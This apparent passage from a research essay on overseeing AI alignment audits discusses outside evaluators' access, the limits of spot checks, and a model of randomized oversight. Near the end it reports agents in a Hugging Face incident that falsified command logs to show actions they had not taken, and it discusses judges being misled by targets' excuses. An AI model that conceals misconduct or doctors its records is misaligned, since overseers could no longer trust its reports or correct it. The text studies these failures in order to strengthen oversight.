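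With this help, the average attack success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and each person explored a wider range of attacks. This matters because no later review can replace asking better questions during the audit. But the suggestions could also narrow what people tried next.

People relied on the agents more at the later stages, where they frequently accepted the flagged failures and draft reports with little change. The drafts may have been good enough to accept. But if an AI-written draft had understated a fault, a person would need to correct it at these stages. Researchers could measure how often this happens by putting known errors into some drafts and counting how many of them people correct.

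Park and colleagues also interviewed four responsible AI practitioners, who wanted to know what an audit had covered, how it had produced its findings, and whether a successful attack still worked after a fix. The practitioners also saw the auditing agents as systems that someone has to maintain and evaluate. A record of coverage would be particularly useful to a second reader, who could see which questions the auditor never asked.

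*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that people will often miss errors in research done by AI, and several of its reasons apply to audit reports. Developers optimise AI work for human approval, so the remaining errors tend to be those people are least likely to notice. AI mistakes may not resemble human mistakes. Agents with shared training make related errors, which are hard to spot across a large body of work. These are arguments rather than measurements, but they suggest that a person should check some transcripts whose reports look sound.

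### Giving outsiders the record

A person can check an audit against its transcripts only if the developer provides them. Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal risk report. They had agreed to do their review before the company changed its terms for outside evaluators, and they expected later reviews to be done under different terms.

Anthropic announced the new terms on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and a team from METR has started to receive access like an employee's. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as the company does, and METR will publish its results. OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements covering four outside assessors, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level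 access that chief executive Sam Altman promised.

METR has also published a proposal to better inform the public about the risk of losing control of frontier AI. Giving evaluators access isn't enough to inform the public, because they may see evidence they can't share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how one compromise worked. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the missing material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

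That assessment concerned the speed of AI research, not the behaviour of a target. If an alignment audit had similar terms, readers would know how much of the verdict rested on hidden transcripts, but they would still have to trust METR's reading of those transcripts. METR's evaluators may also become more sympathetic to Anthropic as they work alongside its staff. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, a rule that would remove a financial motive but not the social influence that Kwak described among bank regulators.

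### The limits of spot checks

Even with full access, people can read only a small part of a large audit. A million-token transcript contains roughly 750,000 words and would take about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Many of the transcripts in METR's Hugging Face investigation were longer than that. The investigators spent about $400,000 on AI analysis, and OpenAI raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

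Random checks are poor at finding rare behaviour. If 4 of 4,100 audit sessions contained a serious fault and people read 300 sessions at random, they would have about a 26% chance of seeing any of the four. Reading the sessions with the worst scores usually works better, but it depends on the judge's scoring. If the judge accepted the target's excuse, the session would get a mild score and nobody would read it.

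Random checks are better suited to testing the judge. Of the same 4,100 sessions, people might read the 300 with the worst scores and a random 300 of the other 3,800. If they found no missed faults in the random sample, the judge could still have missed faults in up to about 1% of those 3,800 sessions, or 38 sessions, at 95% confidence. A clean sample can therefore rule out widespread leniency but not a few serious errors.

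Occasional checks might also discourage misconduct. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) start from the economic principle that a penalty deters misconduct when the expected penalty exceeds the gain. If cheating earns an agent one point and a reviewer checks 1% of its runs, the penalty has to be more than 100 points. A developer can set such a large penalty because it writes the agent's training objective.

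In Gans and Holden's model, rare checks can deter every type of agent, but only if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and the agent can't learn in advance which runs a reviewer will check. If an agent can erase the evidence, a larger penalty may only encourage it to hide its misconduct better. Their example is the Hugging Face incident, in which some agents developed ways to make a record of their commands show actions they hadn't taken. They suggest making concealment harder or reducing what an agent gains from misconduct, for example by giving it credit for stopping. An auditor that gives its target real tools should therefore keep the logs where the target can't change them.
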